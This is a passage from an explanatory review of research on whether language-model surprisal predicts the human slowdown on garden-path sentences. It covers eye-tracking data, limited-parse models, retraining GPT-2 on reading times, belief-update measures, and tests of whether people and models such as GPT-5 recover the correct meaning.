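| Regressive go-past time | The same time plus all rereading until the eyes get past the word | 313 ms longer | 29 ms (an RNNG) |

The percentages are relative. For example, if 20 of every 100 first visits ended in a regression in the control sentences, a rise of 92 per cent would make it about 38 in the garden-path sentences, and a rise of 8 per cent would make it about 22.

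When readers' eyes moved on, GPT-2's prediction was close to the human slowdown, both on the disambiguating word and on the next word, where people slowed by 16 milliseconds and the prediction was again 12. The main exception was the word after the disambiguating word in MV/RR sentences, where even readers who moved on slowed by 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction.

None of the 409 sets came close to predicting how much people slowed down when they looked back at earlier words. The gap was even wider on the next word, where go-past time rose by 584 milliseconds and the largest prediction was again 29. Three families of models predicted less rereading time there than in the control sentences.

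The models often predicted larger effects on forward reading time than on go-past time, the reverse of the human pattern, so they didn't do well on forward reading time only because small effects are easy to match. In ordinary sentences, an unexpected word mainly makes people look at it for longer before moving on, and the regression models applied that relationship to the garden paths. Larger language models trained on more text did no better, and predicted smaller garden-path effects.

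The difficulty that surprisal leaves unexplained occurred on the readings with a regression, which suggests that a garden path sometimes causes serious trouble and sometimes almost none, rather than slowing every reader a little. This fits a parser that sometimes commits to the wrong parse better than one that only adjusts the weight it gives each parse. However, readers in difficulty are more likely to look back, so the readings without a regression were probably the easier ones. The good match for forward reading time therefore applies to readings that went fairly well, not to every reader's first reaction to the disambiguating word. Timkey and colleagues also analysed the more usual measures, which pool both kinds of reading, and reached broadly the same conclusions, though the contrast was less clear.

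### A second look at relative clauses

Eye tracking also changes the conclusion about object relative clauses, such as "The bus driver who the kids followed wondered about the location of a hotel". In self-paced reading, Huang and colleagues again found the slowdown at the verb, later than surprisal theory predicts, but they warned that it might be spillover from earlier words.

Timkey and colleagues found difficulty where surprisal theory predicts it. Forward reading time on "the" was 17 milliseconds longer than on the same word in "The bus driver who followed the kids", and GPT-2 predicted 14. Regressions more than doubled at "the" and rose by 154 per cent at "kids", then fell slightly below the level of the control at "followed". On these data, the timing of the difficulty now supports surprisal theory instead of counting against it. The predicted increases in regressions are still too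 small, at most 36 per cent at "the" and 24 per cent at "kids".

### Comparing words of equal surprisal

These predictions all assume that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. If reading time instead rose gently at low surprisals and steeply at high ones, a time per bit estimated mostly from easy words would underpredict the slowdown in garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues tested this possibility without assuming any particular curve.

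They sorted the garden-path sentences into four equal groups by the surprisal of the disambiguating word. For each group, they chose words from the fillers with surprisals in the same range and at about the same position in the sentence. They then compared how people read the two sets of words. For go-past time and the rate of regressions, they measured the following word, because surprisal affects these measures more strongly there.

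In the lowest of the four ranges of GPT-2 surprisal, 12 to 15 bits, go-past time averaged 802 milliseconds in the fillers and 1,840 in the garden-path sentences. A curve that fits the garden-path sentences in this range would therefore predict more than twice the actual time for the fillers. Changing the curve's shape outside this range would not help, because both sets of words fall within it. The fillers were also much easier in the other three ranges, up to 20 bits. A single curve could fit both sets only by repeatedly rising and falling within each range, so that a slightly more surprising word was sometimes far easier to read. This rules out any steadily rising relationship, straight or curved, between these surprisals and rereading. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap, and the other families of models gave similar results.

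If reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, the predicted slowdown falls well short of the human one. Timkey and colleagues took the highest plausible effect of surprisal on go-past time for any model, 12.4 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, the word after the disambiguation would need about 34 more bits of surprisal in the garden-path sentence than in the control to produce a slowdown of 419 milliseconds, their low estimate of the human effect. The highest surprisal that this model gave any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Even if a word went from complete certainty in the control to 25 bits in the garden path, the predicted slowdown would be only 310 milliseconds.

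Both arguments rely on the surprisals of existing models, so they rule out a different curve relating surprisal to reading time, but not different probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues have since trained language models further on garden-path sentences until their surprisals matched human slowdowns, including on sentences held back from the training. Timkey and colleagues think poor estimates are unlikely to explain their own results. They argue that if the models' probabilities were badly wrong for garden paths, the predictions should also have failed when readers' eyes moved on. But they accept that poor estimates could still explain the results.

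They also acknowledge that the match for forward reading time is only approximate. Even with 368 readers, the plausible range for the 17-millisecond effect runs from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so a prediction half or one and a half times as large would also have fitted. The estimates for individual sentences were even less precise. The study therefore could not test whether surprisal predicts which garden-path sentences slow forward reading most. Testing this would probably take many times more participants.

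### Beyond English

The evidence comes almost entirely from English. In ordinary text, surprisal predicts reading times across a range of languages, but few researchers have repeated the test on difficult structures in languages other than English. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen list Kobzeva and Kush's 2024 study of Norwegian among those in which language models and human readers diverge. The eye-movement study covered only English, so it doesn't show whether the split between moving on and going back also appears in other languages.

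## Why do language models predict too little difficulty?

In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", people slow down by about 200 milliseconds on the word after "remained", while GPT-2 predicts a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds. Researchers have proposed five explanations. The models may have learned from so much text that they rate too few words as unlikely. They may keep track of more parses at once than people can. Their probabilities may be wrong in a way that further training could correct. Surprisal may be the wrong quantity to calculate from those probabilities. Or readers may go through a separate stage of reanalysis, which no measure of expectation covers.

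### Better prediction, worse fit

Until about 2021, the language models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best. The trend then reversed as models grew larger. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The reading data were self-paced reading times from 181 people reading ten stories and eye movements from ten people reading newspaper editorials. They measured how much each model's surprisals improved a regression model that already included factors such as word length and position. In both datasets and all three families, the improvement was largest for the smallest model and shrank with each step up in size.

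The larger models' surprisals underpredicted reading times mainly for nouns, adjectives and proper names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to memorisation. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has processed much of the internet gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers could not guess it. By their estimate, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. The amount of training text seems to be the main cause. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested models at successive points in their training and found that most fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) and then got worse.

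Buxó-Lugo and colleagues point out that in one of the datasets behind this trend, the self-paced reading times for the ten stories were misaligned with the text by one word. The corpus's maintainers discovered the error only in 2025. The trend also appears in eye movements, so it does not depend on that dataset alone.

Too much knowledge could also explain part of the shortfall on garden paths. In the eye-tracking study by Timkey and colleagues, larger models and models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects. But the small models also predicted effects that were far too small, as did networks that Timkey, Dillon and Linzen trained on only 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters. Knowledge of facts and set phrases also helps little in predicting "remained" after "The girl fed the lamb".

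Weakening a model can make it underpredict difficulty even more. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports in its title that the models that best predict reading times for ordinary text resemble n-gram models. But a true n-gram model like Smith and Levy's, which uses only the last few words, predicts no garden-path effect in the horse sentence.

Others doubt that large models fit human data badly. A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, and an experimenter can convert its internal state after any layer into probabilities for the next word. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found that large models fit human data well if the surprisals come from a suitable inner layer. Earlier layers fitted self-paced reading times and first-pass eye movements better, while later layers fitted slower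 responses such as the N400 better. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a further finding that shallow layers best match ordinary reading, while deeper layers best match the difficulty of syntactically challenging constructions.

If that holds up, it saves large models but weakens surprisal theory, which requires a single probability for each word rather than a different one for each kind of sentence. Timkey and colleagues expect early layers to match forward reading time even better than the final layer does, but they expect no layer to account for the time people spend rereading.

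### Fewer parses at once

Oh and Linzen suspect that language models predict too little difficulty at garden paths because they have enough memory to consider several structures at once. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) formalize this idea in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*. They model a reader who holds a fixed number of "particles", each a parse drawn at random, with likelier parses drawn more often. They proved that surprisal is higher on average for a reader with fewer particles, and that the increase is largest at words that fit only an unlikely parse.

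Numbers from one of their simulations show why. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 under the correct parse and 0.004 under the wrong one, and that the sentence so far gives the correct parse a weight of 0.2. A reader who keeps both parses averages the probabilities:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.103, or 3.28 bits

Suppose instead that each reader holds only one parse. One reader in five has the correct parse and a surprisal of 1 bit, while the other four have a surprisal of 7.97 bits. Their average surprisal is 6.57 bits, twice as high as before, although the average probability is still 0.103. The average surprisal is higher because the logarithm turns very small probabilities into very large surprisals.

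In a comparison sentence in which the correct parse has a weight of 0.8, the same calculation gives 1.32 bits for readers with both parses and 2.39 for readers with one. The garden-path effect therefore grows from 1.96 bits to 4.18. If the word were impossible under the wrong parse, some readers would fail to parse the sentence, and the average surprisal would be infinite.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested whether such a limit can account for human reading times. They could not set the number of parses in GPT-2, which has no explicit ones, so they used RNNGs, which predict words together with a parse tree. To limit the parses, they used a procedure called beam search:

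1. Take the parses kept after the previous word.
2. Extend each of them in many ways to reach the next word, and calculate the probability of every extension.
3. Keep the *k* most probable results and delete the rest.

The number *k* is the beam width. The program calculates the probability of the next word by averaging its probability under each surviving parse, giving more weight to likelier parses. With a beam width of 2, both parses that survive after "The girl fed the lamb" may have the girl doing the feeding and differ only in whether a phrase such as "in the barn" will follow. In that case, the program has discarded the parse in which someone feeds the girl before it reaches "remained".

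They trained 20 RNNGs and tested them on the garden-path sentences of the SAP Benchmark at twelve beam widths from 1 to 1,000. Measured in bits, the effect was largest when the models kept two to ten parses and shrank as the beam widened, as the theory predicts. It was smallest with a single parse. That parse was usually a poor one even in the control sentence, so "remained" was about equally surprising in both versions.

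When Timkey, Dillon and Linzen converted the bits to milliseconds, the predicted slowdowns at every beam width were orders of magnitude smaller than the human slowdowns of 64 to 202 milliseconds.

The experimenters used two artificial conditions to test the limits of this approach. In one, they removed every parse with the correct reading from the 1,000 parses of each garden-path sentence, which forced the network down the garden path. In the other, they made sure that a correct parse was present, because even a beam of 1,000 often contained none. The first condition produced larger effects than the second, but both effects were far smaller than those in humans.

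The forced condition failed because the networks gave "remained" too much probability under the wrong parse. The word is ungrammatical on that parse, so a strict grammar would give it a probability of zero, but a neural network gives every word some probability. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen argue that replacing beam search with particles would not help, because both methods only decide which parses survive and do not change how probable a word is under a given parse. The proof by Maina-Kilaas and Levy is still valid, but the amount of extra difficulty depends on how close to zero the next word's probability is under the wrong parse.

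Ordinary filler sentences raise a second problem for the idea that people can track only a fixed number of parses. Surprisals from wider beams fitted these sentences better, with little further improvement beyond about 25 parses. If the limit were five, for example, a beam of five should have fitted both the fillers and the garden paths best.

### Retraining the probabilities

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any neural network could have probabilities that yield the human slowdowns. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the SAP garden-path sentences, with the objective of reducing the gap between people's reading times and those predicted from the model's surprisals. They estimated the milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal only from words outside the difficult region. They also penalised changes in this rate, because in early trials the model had reduced the gap by lowering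 the surprisal of the easy words, which raised the estimated rate and so inflated the predictions for the difficult words.

They had only 23 usable sets of sentences, so they repeated the training 23 times, holding back a different set for testing each time. The training and test sentences had no ambiguous verbs in common, and no words in common from the disambiguating region. For the word after the disambiguating word, the table gives the share of the human slowdown that the small version of GPT-2 predicted.

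| Construction | Before training | After training on all three constructions | After training on this construction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% | 54% |

The trained model also ranked the three constructions in the same order of difficulty as human readers, which it had not done originally. Its surprisals fitted reading times for three collections of ordinary text better than before, although the training had included none of that text.

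Performance on other measures got worse. On one collection of stories, the perplexity of GPT-2 small, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 53 to 80. A perplexity of 80 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens. The increase is about 0.6 bits per token. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical partner, accuracy fell from 82 to 80 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

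Some of what the model learned carried over to constructions it had not trained on. After training on MV/RR sentences alone, its predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds in NP/S sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 in NP/Z sentences. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign of a general mechanism. But the two predictions are nearly equal, while people find NP/Z sentences much harder, so the model may have learned little more than to predict a large slowdown at a verb in an unexpected place.

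If the method could reproduce any pattern of reading times, its results would not be evidence about predictability. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tested it on object relative clauses such as "the reporter that the senator attacked", whose difficulty many researchers attribute to memory. In self-paced reading, people slow down at the verb, but before training the models predicted faster reading there. After training, the best model, GPT-2 large, predicted only 22 per cent of the human slowdown, and in most cases the models' fit to ordinary text got worse.

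This result shows that the method has limits, but why it failed is less clear. In the eye-tracking data, the difficulty appears before the verb, so the slowdown at the verb in self-paced reading could be spillover. Yoshida and colleagues deliberately left spillover out of this test. The models may have failed because memory causes the difficulty, or because the difficulty was assigned to the wrong word in training.

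For garden paths, the success undermines the argument, used in several earlier studies, that surprisal theory is probably wrong if every available model fails. It also creates a problem for the theory's defenders, because the theory holds that *some* set of probabilities predicts reading times without specifying which. Yoshida and colleagues warn that if researchers may train a network in any way they like, they may always be able to construct probabilities that fit, and no result could then count against the theory.

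They propose two solutions. Researchers could restrict the source of the probabilities, for instance to models trained only on ordinary text, in amounts that a person might read or hear. Hale's original theory assumed that expectations reflect how frequent things are in the language. By that standard, the retrained GPT-2 is a doubtful model of expectation, since it predicts English less well than it did before retraining. Alternatively, the theory could claim that the brain actually represents the competing parses and their probabilities, which neuroscience could test. Under this stronger version, readers would already have the correct parse in mind at "remained" and would not need to build it through reanalysis.

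### Measuring the change of parse

The rate of milliseconds per bit of surprisal mostly reflects unexpected vocabulary. If an unexpected structure takes readers more time per bit, a single rate will underestimate the difficulty of garden paths even when the model's probabilities are right.

In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tried to separate the effect of an unexpected word from that of an unexpected structure. In "the newfound microbes were", the word "microbes" is rare, but readers expect a noun there. In "girls trying to save up", the word "trying" is common, but it begins a reduced relative clause, which few readers expect. The researchers trained recurrent networks to predict both the next word and its supertag, a label for how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, "gathered"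 has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree", where it needs only a subject, and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it also needs an object. The syntactic surprisal of a word is essentially the negative log probability of its supertag.

They then used the filler sentences to estimate one rate for ordinary surprisal and another for syntactic surprisal. At the disambiguating word, syntactic surprisal alone predicted a garden-path effect 1.5 to 2.9 milliseconds larger than ordinary surprisal alone did, depending on the construction. The two together predicted a slightly larger effect, but the human effects were still about ten times as large.

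Zhou and colleagues argue that this measure fails to capture garden-path difficulty because it applies only to the supertag of the new word, while at "remained" the reader has to revise the analysis of "fed", three words earlier. The measure can also be above zero when a word has changed none of the reader's beliefs. Zhou and colleagues instead propose Syntactic Belief Update, which compares the probabilities of whole parse trees before and after each word and leaves out how predictable the word itself was.

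One of the two parts of surprisal is such an update. Of the 6.64 bits at "remained" in the earlier two-parse example, 4.32 are belief update and 2.32 come from the word itself. The garden-path effect in that example is 4.32 bits whether it is measured by surprisal or by belief update, so the two measures differ in ordinary sentences. An unexpected noun such as "table" after "The dog chased the" has a high surprisal but almost no belief update. A rate estimated from belief updates therefore excludes the bits that come from vocabulary, which each add little reading time.

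Zhou and colleagues also changed the way of measuring the update. They used a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable setting α:

D(new ‖ old) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ new(T) × (new(T) / old(T))^(α − 1)

Here T is a parse tree. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Levy used. Higher values of α give more influence to the parses that have gained most. Suppose that at "remained" the weight of the correct parse rises from 0.05 to only 0.9, and the wrong parse keeps the other 0.1. The update is then 3.43 bits with α close to 1 and 4.02 bits with α = 2.

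Zhou and colleagues retrained RoBERTa as a parser to calculate the trees' probabilities. RoBERTa normally uses context from both sides of a word, so they hid the words that a reader would not yet have seen. They compared its belief updates with ordinary surprisal and the supertag measure on the SAP data. Only the belief update reproduced the human order, with NP/S easiest and MV/RR hardest. Surprisal predicted that MV/RR sentences would be about as easy as NP/S sentences, and the supertag measure did not distinguish MV/RR from NP/Z. Higher values of α brought the belief update's predictions closer to the human results. Zhou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond mainly to changes in their few most probable parses, perhaps because they do not keep the others.

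The measure still predicted too small a slowdown, even when Zhou and colleagues fitted it directly to reading times from the garden-path sentences. The shortfall was larger when they estimated the rate from fillers. The measure was also no better than competing measures at predicting which sentences within a construction are hardest. All the MV/RR sentences require nearly the same change to the tree, so they get similar values, although people find some harder than others.

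A steeper relationship between belief updates and reading difficulty might make up the difference between predicted and observed difficulty. Timkey and colleagues ruled out any steadily rising curve between existing models' surprisals and rereading, but their result does not extend to belief updates, because a filler word with a surprisal of 15 bits may barely change the parse.

### A missing second stage

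The remaining explanation is that people do something besides prediction after they read an unexpected word. The best evidence is that surprisal roughly matches reading times when the eyes move on from the disambiguating word, but not when they go back to earlier text. The other explanations, that surprisal is the wrong measure or that the models are badly trained, do not obviously account for this difference.

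According to Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, a two-stage model would need a measure of ordinary processing difficulty, a way to detect that parsing has failed, and a measure of the difficulty of reanalysis. Surprisal could supply the first. A sudden jump in surprisal, perhaps relative to how rare the word is in general, could signal that parsing has failed. Existing language models lack a measure of the difficulty of reanalysis.

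That gap also weakens the case for reanalysis. Arehalli and colleagues point out that theories with a second stage seldom predict how many milliseconds that stage should take, so it is hard to tell whether they would do better than surprisal. A theory that attributes all unexplained time to reanalysis will fit any result. However, Zhou and colleagues cite work by Dario Paape and Shravan Vasishth in which models with several stages explained garden-path slowdowns better than models without reanalysis.

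A second stage would also have to cover more than successful reanalysis, since language models underestimate the slowdown at agreement errors too.

The surprisal and reanalysis accounts can also both be true. Yoshida and colleagues note that reanalysis, taken literally, means that the reader gave the correct parse zero probability before "remained". But surprisal theory can describe what the reader's expectations should be, which doesn't require the reader to have every parse in mind. Reanalysis could then be how a reader with limited memory makes a large change of belief.

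### Are the models' probabilities interchangeable?

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to treating GPT-2, Pythia and other models as alternative sources of the same quantity, as all these tests do. They compared GPT-2, a Pythia model of similar size and RoBERTa on 3,085 sentences that people had completed in a cloze task. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but the models computed them differently. The probability of the words people had chosen rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, but changed sharply at the last step in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The top predictions from Pythia's early layers were mostly fragments of code and strings of symbols, while GPT-2's were mostly common words.

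Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers should not try dozens of models and adopt the one that fits best, because a good fit does not explain how people read. They object to giving models a human-like memory for the same reason. If a worse predictor fits people better, they argue, researchers should ask what this reveals about reading, and perhaps accept that surprisal is useful only up to a point.

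This criticism applies most directly to surprisals from inner layers, since the same layer may contain whole words in one model and fragments in another. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models predict too little difficulty, because surprisal theory makes predictions from the final probabilities alone. Timkey and colleagues also found that all 409 of their sets of estimates failed in the same way, so their result does not depend on choosing one set, and the design of one network is less likely to be the cause.

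### Tests that would separate the explanations

The retrained GPT-2 has not yet been tested on eye movements, the data that are hardest for surprisal theory to explain. Yoshida and colleagues used only self-paced reading times, and the 409 sets in the eye-tracking study did not include retrained models. Running these models on the eye movements would be a serious test of the theory. The original GPT-2 predicts an extra 12 milliseconds when the eyes move on from the disambiguating word, close to the human 17. Retraining made the predicted slowdowns in self-paced reading four to ten times as large. If forward reading time rose by the same factor, the prediction would be about 50 to 125 milliseconds, far more than the human slowdown. A retrained model that matched both forward reading and rereading would be strong evidence that the original probabilities were at fault. If it matched rereading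 only by predicting too much slowdown in forward reading, the result would favour a second stage.

In Maina-Kilaas and Levy's theory, the reader keeps a limited set of parses, called particles, and draws a new set from the old one after every word. An unlikely parse can drop out by chance at each draw and cannot return, so the garden-path effect should grow with every word before the disambiguation, even if those words carry no information about the structure. If readers kept all parses, such words should not increase the effect. People do have more trouble after long ambiguous phrases, but Levy's explanation that long phrases are usually objects would also account for this. A test of the theory therefore needs extra words that don't change the probabilities of the parses.

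To test Syntactic Belief Update, experimenters could choose words from ordinary text that have equal surprisal but change the reader's beliefs about the structure by different amounts. If changes in belief cause the difficulty, readers should go back more often at the words that change their beliefs more. To test a theory of reanalysis, experimenters would need two constructions in which the disambiguating word changes the reader's beliefs equally but one parse is harder to rebuild than the other. Grodner and colleagues came close to this when they lengthened the subjects of NP/Z sentences and most of the extra difficulty disappeared, but they had no language model to check that the changes in belief were equal.

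## Do people and language models end up with the right meaning?

Many people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" say that the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't specify what he hunted. Language models often give the same answer. However, this answer may be a sensible guess rather than a sign of a wrong parse.

### What readers believe afterwards

Most psycholinguists used to assume that readers either recover fully from a garden path or get no coherent meaning from the sentence. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) tested whether readers instead correct their reading of the second half of the sentence but keep their first reading of the first half. In the first two experiments, 72 students read sentences like the one about the deer, answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?"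 and rated their confidence in the answer. The correct answer to all 42 experimental questions was "no", so the experimenters added 42 filler sentences with the same clause order and questions whose correct answer was "yes".

People often gave wrong answers with confidence. Errors were more common when the ambiguous phrase was long, as in "the deer that was brown and graceful", and less common when the deer "paced in the zoo" instead of running into the woods, since people seldom hunt in zoos. One experiment showed the words one at a time in quick succession. The other kept the whole sentence on the screen for as long as the reader wanted, and readers still misinterpreted it, so they had not simply forgotten the early words.

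The control sentence in these experiments was "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". It removes the garden path, but it also gives Bill something else to hunt, so readers have much less reason to guess "yes" when asked whether Bill hunted the deer. Later experiments in the series therefore kept the same words in the control sentences and either changed the order of the clauses or added a comma after the first verb.

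According to the summary in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), people wrongly said that the man hunted the deer about 60 per cent of the time, but correctly said that the deer ran nearly 90 per cent of the time. Many of them must have believed both, although no single parse makes the deer both the object of "hunted" and the subject of "ran". In the last experiment of the series, people answered the question about hunting correctly 35.4 per cent of the time without the comma and 73.4 per cent with it. Guesswork and carelessness can explain the 27 per cent error rate with the comma, and the garden path added another 38 percentage points.

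Christianson and colleagues expected the objection that people were only drawing a reasonable inference, and they answered it partly by using a second kind of verb. "Hunt" is optionally transitive, meaning that it can appear with or without an object. Without one, the prey is unspecified, so readers can infer what was hunted without contradicting the sentence. "Dress" without an object is reflexive, meaning that the person is dressing herself. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna dressed herself, so the belief that she dressed the baby contradicts the sentence. Readers often ended up with this belief too, which inference alone does not explain.

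### Unfinished repair or leftover meaning

Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers stop repairing a sentence once they have a meaning that satisfies them. Fernanda Ferreira, one of the four researchers, developed this idea into the theory of "good-enough" processing, which holds that people try to reach a sensible meaning quickly and check every detail of the structure only if something, such as a question, makes them.

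Christianson, Williams and colleagues (2006) found that older adults accepted the wrong reading more often than younger ones when the verb was optionally transitive. People with a larger working memory were more likely to correctly answer questions like "Did Anna dress herself?" The researchers took this as evidence that full reanalysis takes effort that some readers cannot or will not make.

The repair could be incomplete because the reader never builds the correct parse, or because they build it without discarding the first one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by tracking the eye movements of 24 students. One of their sentences began "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself", followed by a deadline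 for replying. "Himself" has to refer to the subject of "gave". In the correct parse that subject is David's father, but in the first parse he is the object of "telephoned".

The experimenters then replaced "father" with "mother". Readers who have built the correct parse should slow down at "himself", because it clashes with "mother". The clash should be weaker or absent for readers who have not, because they have no suitable subject for "gave". The clash slowed readers in both the garden-path sentence and a version with a comma, which suggests that they had built the correct parse. In a second experiment, the abandoned meaning interfered with reading a follow-up sentence that assumed the correct one. Slattery and colleagues concluded that readers repair the parse but do not erase the first one.

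This fits the finding that nearly everyone knows the deer ran. But the experiment had only 24 readers, so it could have missed a somewhat weaker clash after the garden path, which would mean that repair sometimes fails. The ambiguous phrase was also only two words long, and Christianson and colleagues found more misinterpretation after long phrases. Readers may complete the repair in easy garden paths but give up in harder ones.

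### Early tests on language models

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, used language models to simulate the participants. They gave five GPT models a short text in which a named person, such as Ms. Olson, judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and had each model complete the verdict. They used 1,000 names, each standing for one simulated participant. The sentences were 24 garden-path sentences from Christianson and colleagues and the same sentences with a comma added.

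The two smallest models tended to call both the garden-path sentences and their controls ungrammatical. The largest rejected every garden-path sentence more often than its control, and it also rejected more garden paths than controls in a new set that the researchers wrote in case the model had memorised the originals. But a grammaticality judgement does not show what a reader took the sentence to mean. Aher and colleagues compared the simulated judgements with how often people misunderstood the sentences, and a person can misunderstand a sentence without noticing anything wrong with it.

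Li and colleagues asked models about the meaning directly. They divided the same 24 sentences into five chunks and, after each chunk, compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to "Did the man hunt the deer?" A model that recovers from the garden path should favour "yes" before "ran" and "no" afterwards. None of the four models (GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa) made this switch when the sentence had no comma, and only LLaMA-2 did when it had one. By the end of the sentence, though, every model except RoBERTa gave significantly more correct answers with the comma than without it, as people do. LLaMA-2's scores were close to the human ones in both versions.

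They also extracted parse trees from the internal states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They trained a transformation that turns the numbers for each word into distances between words, then linked the closest words into a tree. Without the comma, the tree had changed to the correct structure by the end of the sentence in 4 of the 24 sentences for GPT-2 and 11 for RoBERTa. With the comma, it was correct in 12 and 15. RoBERTa's trees were correct more often, but its answers matched people's poorly. A model's internal states can apparently contain information about the correct parse that the model doesn't use to answer the question.

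### Three possible causes of error

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and a much larger set of models the same questions, to test three explanations of the errors:

- Reanalysis is hard. If so, errors should be rarer when the clauses change places, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".
- The wrong reading is plausible. Errors should be rarer if a child runs into the woods instead of a deer.
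- The verb seems to need an object. Errors should be rarer with "wash", which can mean "wash oneself", than with "hunt". The researchers put verbs like "drop" in the same group, because "the ball dropped" is complete without an object.

The 69 sets contained 228 sentences. Each sentence came with a simple question, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", or a question about the wrong reading. Ten people responded to each combination of sentence and question, and each person saw only one test sentence, so nobody could learn to expect the trick. The words appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, and people had five seconds to answer.

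Across all versions of the sentences, people answered 95.4 per cent of the simple questions correctly but only 37.0 per cent of the questions about the wrong reading. The results supported all three explanations. Plausibility had a larger effect than clause order. The benefit of reordering was very clear for verbs like "wash", but for plausible sentences with verbs like "hunt", including the one about the deer, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.065).

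The same factors generally affected the models, especially the larger ones, in the same direction. OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate, averaging 78 per cent. Larger models' difficulty with individual sentences also matched people's more closely. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

Amouyal and colleagues also had models paraphrase each sentence as two sentences. The correct paraphrase of the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all models were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the clauses were reversed, but every model did worse on the garden paths. Inference is a less likely explanation here, because a paraphrase should repeat only what the sentence states, and the models rarely wrote that the man hunted the deer when they paraphrased the reversed version. But the reversed sentence is also easier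 to divide, since "while" marks where to split it. People make similar mistakes. In a 2009 experiment by Nikole Patson and colleagues, 21 per cent of people's paraphrases were correct when the original sentence had no comma, and 62 per cent when it had one.

In the last task, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew the sentences. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew a boy washing a dog, but it drew the reordered sentence correctly. Across the whole set, its pictures combined the wrong reading with the correct main clause more often for garden-path sentences than for reordered ones, and more often when the wrong reading was plausible.

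### Seven structures and 31 models

The same researchers then compared garden paths with other difficult sentences in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025). They tested 31 models on four kinds of garden path and three other structures. The October 2025 preprint and the version published at a conference in July 2026 have the same main scores. People again saw one word at a time, and each answered a single question about one test sentence.

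The table gives the percentage of answers the researchers scored as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 cannot answer without reasoning, so they ran it at low and high reasoning effort. The last column gives GPT-5's low-effort score on a control sentence without the difficulty.

| Sentence | Question and scored answer | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
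| NP/Z: While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13.3 | 32 | 87 | 27 |
| NP/VP: The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? No | 18.5 | 45 | 81 | 80 |
| NP/S: The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 29.7 | 45 | 92 | 53 |
| MV/RR: The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? No | 41.7 | 65 | 94 | 98 |
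| Several negations: No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28.0 | 83 | 82 | 94 |
| Double embedding: The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32.3 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| Similar nouns: The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 36.9 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

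In the NP/VP sentence, "houses" looks like a noun but is the verb: the building complex provides homes for married soldiers.

People averaged 25.8 per cent on the garden paths and 32.4 per cent on the other structures. GPT-5 at low effort averaged 46.8 per cent on the garden paths and 93.7 per cent on the others. Other models differed widely. OpenAI's earlier o3 beat GPT-5 on garden paths, with 66.5 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 19.5 per cent on garden paths, below the human average, but 83.0 per cent on the other structures. One of Meta's Llama models, with 11 billion parameters, did better on garden paths (65.7 per cent) than on the other structures (54.3 per cent).

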